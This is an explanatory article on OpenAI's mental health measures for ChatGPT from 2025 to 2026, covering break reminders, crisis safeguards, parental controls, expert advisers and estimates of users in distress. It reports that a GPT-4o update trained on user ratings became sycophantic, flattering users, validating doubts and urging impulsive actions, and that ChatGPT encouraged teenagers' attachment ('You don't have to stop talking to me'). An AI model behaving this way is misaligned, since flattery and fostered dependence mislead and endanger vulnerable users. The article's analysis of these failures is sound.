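# ChatGPT and user well-being: OpenAI's mental health measures since 2025

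## How ChatGPT's growth led to the break reminders of August 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released it in late 2022 as a demonstration, and it grew faster than any consumer product before it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, reported 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion by September 2026.

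Some people talk to ChatGPT about private troubles, and some rely on it heavily or turn to it in a mental health crisis. During 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treats these users. In August it added reminders to take a break, a few months after it had released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and had to withdraw it within days. It later added crisis safeguards and parental controls, appointed a council of outside experts, and published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania.

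### Who ran ChatGPT

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that make money, and was on the team that released ChatGPT a few months later. He became head of ChatGPT in 2025, at 30. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this history in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Muppidi, Drew and colleagues, in a profile for The Information, counted him among OpenAI's most influential leaders.

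Fidji Simo joined OpenAI above Turley as CEO of Applications, in charge of product and business. She had run the Facebook app at Meta and then the grocery delivery company Instacart, where Turley had also worked. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, dates her arrival to May 2025, when OpenAI announced the appointment. She started in mid-August, after the break reminders launched.

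Neither Simo nor Turley holds the same job now. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reports that in May, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman formally took over product strategy and Turley moved to the division that sells to businesses. Thibault Sottiaux, who led the coding product Codex, took charge of the central product team, which is merging ChatGPT with other OpenAI software. Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice-president, took over consumer products. None of the reports mentions anyone taking Turley's old title.

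In July, Simo became a part-time adviser, and OpenAI split her duties three ways (Stanciuc, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, 2026). Brockman took over the ChatGPT business (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure*, 2026). His remit grew further in November, when OpenAI hired a chief corporate affairs officer who reports to him (Constantin, *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'*, 2026).

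### Counting the people who come back

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial. His colleagues were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed other researchers, and some of them asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT.

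By April 2025 the return rate, the share of users who come back to a product within a set time, had become an important measure for the product team. An example is the share of Monday's ChatGPT users who opened it again on Tuesday. The rate is easy to compute but much harder to interpret. A student who returns because yesterday's algebra explanation was good and someone who can't stop talking to the chatbot at night both count as returning users.

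The product team also relied on A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users before it releases a new model to everyone. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Tests of this kind are bad at detecting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with the user instead of saying what is true or useful, because the people rating the answers are the ones being flattered.

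### The update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known inside the company as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

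Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. A member of the team said HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

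OpenAI gave a milder account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. In both, OpenAI put good user metrics ahead of a warning from its own specialists.

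OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. Complaints started at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began withdrawing the update completely, which took about a day.

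The sycophancy came from how the model was trained. In one stage of training, the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight on each shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effect worse in some cases. The company's first, shorter explanation, preserved in a forum copy of *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

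OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The problem remained after OpenAI withdrew HH. The version it restored, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", and they may well have been more balanced than HH's. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements. HH was ChatGPT's default for only a few days, while GG was the default before and after it, so HH alone cannot explain the troubling conversations that people had with ChatGPT that spring and summer.

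### The study with MIT

By then OpenAI had already completed its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. A more humanlike voice mode, which the company demonstrated in May 2024, had prompted the study. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 participants.

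In their summary of the two parts, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. These users' conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names for the chatbot or talk of AI consciousness.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial in detail; four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Participants agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice, an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (any topic, a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic). They predicted each person's score in week four from their starting score, assigned condition,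 age, gender and average time spent per day.

| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for more daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5) | 1.20 | +0.04 |

All four coefficients are statistically significant and link more time with ChatGPT to worse outcomes. People who used it more ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Starting levels were also strong predictors, with a coefficient of 0.88 for loneliness.

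None of this shows that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the mode and the topic but let each participant choose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the break-up, and adjusting for loneliness in week zero wouldn't account for that. Assigning participants to the engaging voice did increase the time they spent, to 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text, but the voice also changed the content of the conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

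In the random comparisons, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. Those advantages faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. The newspaper's summary that voice mode made no difference is too simple. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

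The study is also limited because its participants used ChatGPT much less than the people OpenAI was worried about, who spent hours on it. The average participant used it for 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest users for 27.65 minutes.

### The post of 4 August 2025

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a short post that mentioned the April failure and announced three changes.

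The break reminder was the only measure with a date, and it went live that day. During a long session, a pop-up appears with the heading "Just checking in" and the text "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button is clearly labeled as a way to stop. OpenAI did not specify how long a session must last to trigger the message, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear.

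OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had, in what it called rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It was developing tools to better detect such signs of distress, so that ChatGPT could respond appropriately and direct people to evidence-based resources. The post gave no release date for the tools.

The last change concerned personal decisions. OpenAI wrote that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give a verdict. This behaviour was "rolling out soon". The reasoning fits what had gone wrong in April. The user describes only one side of the relationship, and a model trained to please will tend to endorse the answer the user already favours.

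OpenAI's post gave no evidence that any of these measures work. It said that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped write scoring guides for long conversations and that an advisory group was being formed, but it reported no trial of the reminder and no figure for how many people stop when they see it. OpenAI could get this evidence from an A/B test that shows the reminder to half of its long-session users and compares how long each group continues and how they feel a month later.

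The outside tests that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe examined the answers of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model later in August, not the break reminders. The MIT lab found GPT-5 much improved in simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, a problem close to the one the reminders are meant to address.

### Attention and return visits

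In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It added that it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

These statements are compatible in principle, because time per visit and number of visits are different measures. People consult a good reference book often but briefly, for example. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that its interests coincide with users' because it earns money when people find ChatGPT useful enough to keep subscribing.

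A rising return rate is weak evidence that a chatbot has become more useful, because a more flattering chatbot would also be expected to bring people back. The best evidence of this comes from OpenAI itself. People returned to HH more often than to its rivals, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it told people what they wanted to hear.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, she tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI was then supplying the companion app Replika, whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Staff disagreed about whether this was too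 risky or adults should be free to do as they liked.

Her objection assumes only that teams choose between versions partly by how many people return, as they did in April, not that anyone at OpenAI wants users hooked. The pressure to choose this way did not ease after August. In October, a "Code Orange" memo from Turley came with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Break reminders don't change how OpenAI chooses its models. OpenAI had addressed that choice in its post of 2 May, when it committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good, but the August post did not repeat the commitment.

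## Crisis safeguards, parental controls and the expert council from late August 2025

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he took his own life, sued OpenAI. The same day the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which described how ChatGPT was supposed to respond to people in crisis. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to wait for its next big update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases", which it did not name, had changed its mind.

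### The layers of protection and where they failed

OpenAI used several safeguards so that if one failed, another could still work. Since early 2023, it had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and steer users towards help. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is meant to refer them to the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK or an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

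Separate programs called classifiers check the model's answers, and the system blocks any that they flag as breaking the safety rules. These safeguards are stricter for minors and for people who haven't logged in.

When a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers could ban the account and, if the threat was serious and imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered these conversations too private, so much depended on whether a user planning suicide called the crisis line shown on the screen.

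One of the two failures OpenAI admitted was that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain why this happens. A likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, and after hundreds of messages most of that text reflects the user's own view.

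The classifiers also failed by sometimes letting through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds, but a more sensitive classifier also blocks more harmless answers, such as those to a nurse or a novelist.

Together these are worse than either alone. The classifiers are meant to catch bad answers that get past the model's training. Such answers are most common in long conversations, which the most dependent users also tend to have. The problem remained in October, when a Stanford lab directed by Nina Vasan tested GPT-5 with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Vasan told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5's advice was much better than GPT-4o's but that the model could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable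 in long conversations.

The safeguards had also been built around acute self-harm, which left other dangers uncovered. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it with curious replies. OpenAI was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest instead.

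### Sending distressed users to a different model

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days. OpenAI had recently added a router that chooses either a fast chat model or a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, for each message. Under one of the plans, the router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected.

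The argument for this is that OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its safety guidelines before they reply. In its own tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them. That should help with the failure in long conversations. It doesn't help users whose distress goes undetected, because the router has to detect a problem before it can switch models, and OpenAI had just admitted that its classifiers underestimated the severity of users' distress.

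Overriding the user's choice of model mattered because some people preferred GPT-4o to its safer replacement, GPT-5. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It did not give the underlying rates, so the number of such answers that remained is unknown. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Parental controls and alerts

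OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to the account of a teenager aged 13 or over by email invitation. They can then switch off features such as memory and chat history, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and adjust the rules for age-appropriate answers, which are on by default.

The most consequential feature alerts parents when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI was prepared to go further for minors than for adults. Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control* quotes Altman as saying the company would try to reach the parents if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had ruled out referring self-harm cases to the police.

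All of this depends on a linked account, and the teenager can refuse the link or undo it at any time. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025, after the controls had launched. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, its Youth AI Safety Institute later argued that such controls do little for most households because parents tend not to understand them or turn them on, as it had already seen with social media.

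### Age prediction and Trusted Contact

In January 2026 OpenAI said it would stop relying only on the age that users give. A machine learning model now estimates whether someone is under 18 from their stated age, how old the account is, when and how they use it, and what they talk about. If the model classifies the user as a minor, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can remove these settings by proving their age to an outside verification company.

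Adults got their own version of the parental alert in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

- The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
- If automated monitoring later finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
- A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, with a target of under an hour.
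- If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It contains no details or transcript.

This involves a person in the response to self-harm, whereas the August 2025 safeguards had mostly offered a phone number. It also respects the privacy concern OpenAI had raised, since users choose the contact in advance and can remove them at any time. But users have to set it up before a crisis, and an isolated person may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI's announcement contained no trial results.

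### ChatGPT for Teens and the test of October 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought its protections for minors together as ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features added to the ordinary ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. New features included parental alerts about eating disorders and more control over a tutoring function called Study mode. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

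Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in total. Based on the results, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" on 7 October and called on OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT until the problems were fixed. Its summary describes failures in five areas: parental alerts, crisis referrals, friend-like talk, Study mode and age detection.

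Some protections worked. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of what it told teenagers in crisis to be sound.

**Parental alerts.** Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. In the institute's wider testing, four alerts arrived, all for accounts with weeks of earlier sensitive conversations. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic.

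The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI objected that a newly linked account can take several hours to activate. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the "bulk" of the testing may have finished before then. The objection has some merit because the accounts that produced alerts had been both linked and used for weeks, so the test cannot separate the effect of history from that of linking time. But some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), the institute's own account of the work, puts some of the failures "well beyond that window". The institute did not publish how many accounts had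 been linked for less than three hours and how many for longer, which one would need to know to settle the question.

Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who links an account in the afternoon may get no warning that evening. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after the institute's tests. More sensitive alerts would also carry risks. One of the four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a message to him could have put her in danger.

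Before testing began, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| Share of answers to the 201 prompts that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
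| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the fourth row. That result is poor, but the earlier one was nearly as poor, since the change from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts. The share of answers naming a hotline fell more, and the fall was concentrated in a few subjects. It went from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

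Nearly all the earlier answers included a question for the teenager, often about whether they were safe or had physical symptoms. After the launch, only 13% did. The new answers were about half as long but harder to read.

It is unclear whether the teen mode caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that it ran the two rounds of testing weeks apart and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed with each other. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 over the same period. Both claims could be true, since real teenagers don't raise subjects in the same proportions as a list of test prompts, but outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes its figures.

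**Friend-like talk.** On 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, ChatGPT's answers hardly changed after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely did so when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT. The MIT lab had found a similar weakness in GPT-5 a year earlier. Break reminders did little to make up for it, because testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

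Parents can set hours in which new chats start in Study mode, which guides students towards an answer. Teenagers could leave it by deleting a short tag from their message or clicking "Show me the answer". OpenAI told Fried that the exit was deliberate and that it had made the feature flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. The disagreement is about what the control is for and has little bearing on mental health.

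**Age detection.** Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts. Some said outright that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. OpenAI said that its system requires several signals and can take up to two weeks, with weaker extra protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction never works, but it does show that a child who lies about their birthday can spend a week in the adult version, even after telling ChatGPT their real age.

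Late in a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted with a prompt to choose which of two responses they preferred. OpenAI uses such comparisons to choose between models, which connects the test to the events of April 2025.

According to the Associated Press, Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. If that creates a bias, it would probably favour OpenAI, which makes the harsh rating a little more credible.

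### The Expert Council and the physicians

OpenAI had begun consulting outside researchers informally while it designed the parental controls. On 14 October 2025 it announced eight of them as its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* gives the original list:

- David Bickham (Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard), who studies social media and young people's mental health
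- Mathilde Cerioli (everyone.AI, a nonprofit), who studies AI and children's development
- Munmun De Choudhury (Georgia Tech), who uses computational methods to study mental health online
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary (Hunter College), a psychologist who makes digital games for mental health
- Sara Johansen (Stanford), a psychiatrist
- David Mohr (Northwestern), who studies technology for treating depression and anxiety
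- Andrew Przybylski (Oxford), a psychologist who studies technology use
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and health foundation president

The council advises OpenAI, which makes the decisions. OpenAI says in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that individual members helped it choose which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents, and that their comments shaped the tone of the alerts. The council later contributed to Trusted Contact. Its broader task is to help define healthy use of AI, which OpenAI had previously judged by relying heavily on whether people came back.

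The Global Physician Network is larger than the council and works more directly on the model's responses. In September 2025 it had more than 250 doctors with experience in 60 countries, including about 90 who had already advised on mental health conversations. While the council might discuss whether to tell a parent about a teenager's distress, clinicians in the network help decide how ChatGPT should respond to the teenager and test whether it does so.

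The council had no suicide prevention specialist. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), drawing on reporting by Ars Technica, called this striking so soon after the Raine lawsuit and noted that more than forty experts had urged OpenAI a month earlier to involve people with experience in suicide prevention. OpenAI pointed to its other partners, including the network, whose members cover psychiatry and crisis intervention. Their involvement addresses the concern that nobody with relevant training reviews ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't explain why the group that helps set priorities lacked expertise in the problem at issue in the lawsuit.

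By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members and no longer included Johansen and Przybylski. It gave no date or reason for the change.

### "Code Orange" and adult mode

In mid-October, around the time of the council's launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. Users would be able to pick a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, after some had complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. Adults would also be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had barred developers from offering since 2021.

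That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users. Turley had presented the safer model as a commercial problem, which put the people responsible for safety and those responsible for growth under opposing pressures. The growth goal doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach it.

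According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, Altman had announced the erotic feature, known as adult mode, without telling his staff. OpenAI said it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being. When it briefed the members in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

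At one point, OpenAI's age detection misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would mean around 12 million of them were classed as adults.

OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the council objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and later postponed it indefinitely. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributes the delay to both the advisers' warnings and the faulty age checks, so it is hard to tell how much the council's vote influenced the decision. The company told reporters that adult mode was still coming.

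## The October 2025 estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, about two weeks after Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues, the company published estimates of how many users showed signs of such issues. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of distress and gives a share of weekly active users and a share of messages for each. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

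| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI based these estimates on signs in users' messages and did not diagnose anyone. One user can show several signs, so adding up the rows could count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

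OpenAI's suicide estimate for users covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while its estimate for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them, the message might count towards the 0.05% of messages without the user being counted among the 1.2 million. The number of users who hint at suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 1.2 million, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

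### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. In a hypothetical week, 1,000,000 people use a chatbot and 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 of the 700, along with about 999 of the other 999,300 users. Only about 39% of the roughly 1,629 people flagged would be true cases. A company that counted everyone flagged would report a share of 0.16%, more than double the true 0.07%.

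A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In the example, (0.1629% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives back 0.07%. But the correction works only if the company knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If the real rate were 0.12% and the company assumed 0.1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.092%, almost a third too high. Telling those two rates apart would require checking roughly 100,000 ordinary users by hand.

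OpenAI said it accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish how often its detector is right, how many cases it misses, how many conversations it sampled or a margin of error. It also did not say whether it had corrected the percentages. The estimates could be too high or too low, because false alarms raise them and missed cases lower them. OpenAI called the figures its current best estimates and said they might "change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

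Human readers can check only a small fraction of ChatGPT messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

### Comparison with the general population

Platformer compared the estimates with figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users have unusually good mental health.

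The main difference between the two figures is the period they cover. Someone who has suicidal thoughts for two weeks in March counts towards the yearly rate, but would count towards OpenAI's figure only in a week when they told ChatGPT about those thoughts. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people made up OpenAI's figure every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people every week. OpenAI did not publish how much the group changes from week to week, so nobody outside the company can narrow this range.

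The definitions differ too. The American figure covers serious thoughts of suicide, whereas OpenAI counted explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The American figure also covers only one age group in one country, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world.

Rates of psychosis are even harder to compare. Some clinicians think OpenAI's figures understate the risk, and Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which excerpts the New York Times investigation, puts the share of people prone to delusional thinking at 5% to 15%. But being prone to delusions is much more common than showing signs of psychosis in a particular week. A fair comparison would need a weekly rate for people of the same ages and countries as ChatGPT's users.

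Some users are also more likely than others to bring their troubles to ChatGPT. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe distress, almost half had. Even an accurate weekly count would therefore reflect both how many people are unwell and how many of them tell a chatbot. Such a count can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone ill.

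### The missing trend

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, responded the same week in a New York Times essay. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's abridged reprint, he calls the statistics a small step but objects that OpenAI left out historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He wants regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety data.

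The objection is strong because Altman had just claimed that the problem was under control, and a single week's percentages can't show change. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers in October with those in August, so it evidently had some earlier data. But it published nothing on how many users were in distress in the spring and early summer of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model and many of the most troubling conversations took place. Outside researchers can't produce those figures because they have no access to the conversations.

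OpenAI has noted that as it improves its definitions and detectors, new measurements may not be comparable with old ones. It could get comparable figures by running the new detector on a stored sample of old conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow.

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published new percentages since then. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users. At the October 2025 percentages, at least 700,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. There is no particular reason to assume the percentages stayed the same, because both the models and their users have changed.

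### What OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do

The rest of the announcement was about how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations. For each kind, OpenAI writes a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and which responses the company does and doesn't want. OpenAI uses the guide to train the model and track its performance.

The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI did not give depression the same priority because it thought its work on suicide already addressed the most acute cases. The taxonomy for emotional reliance is meant to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

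OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Its models should now explicitly:

- support and respect users' relationships with other people
- avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to distress
- respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania
- pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk

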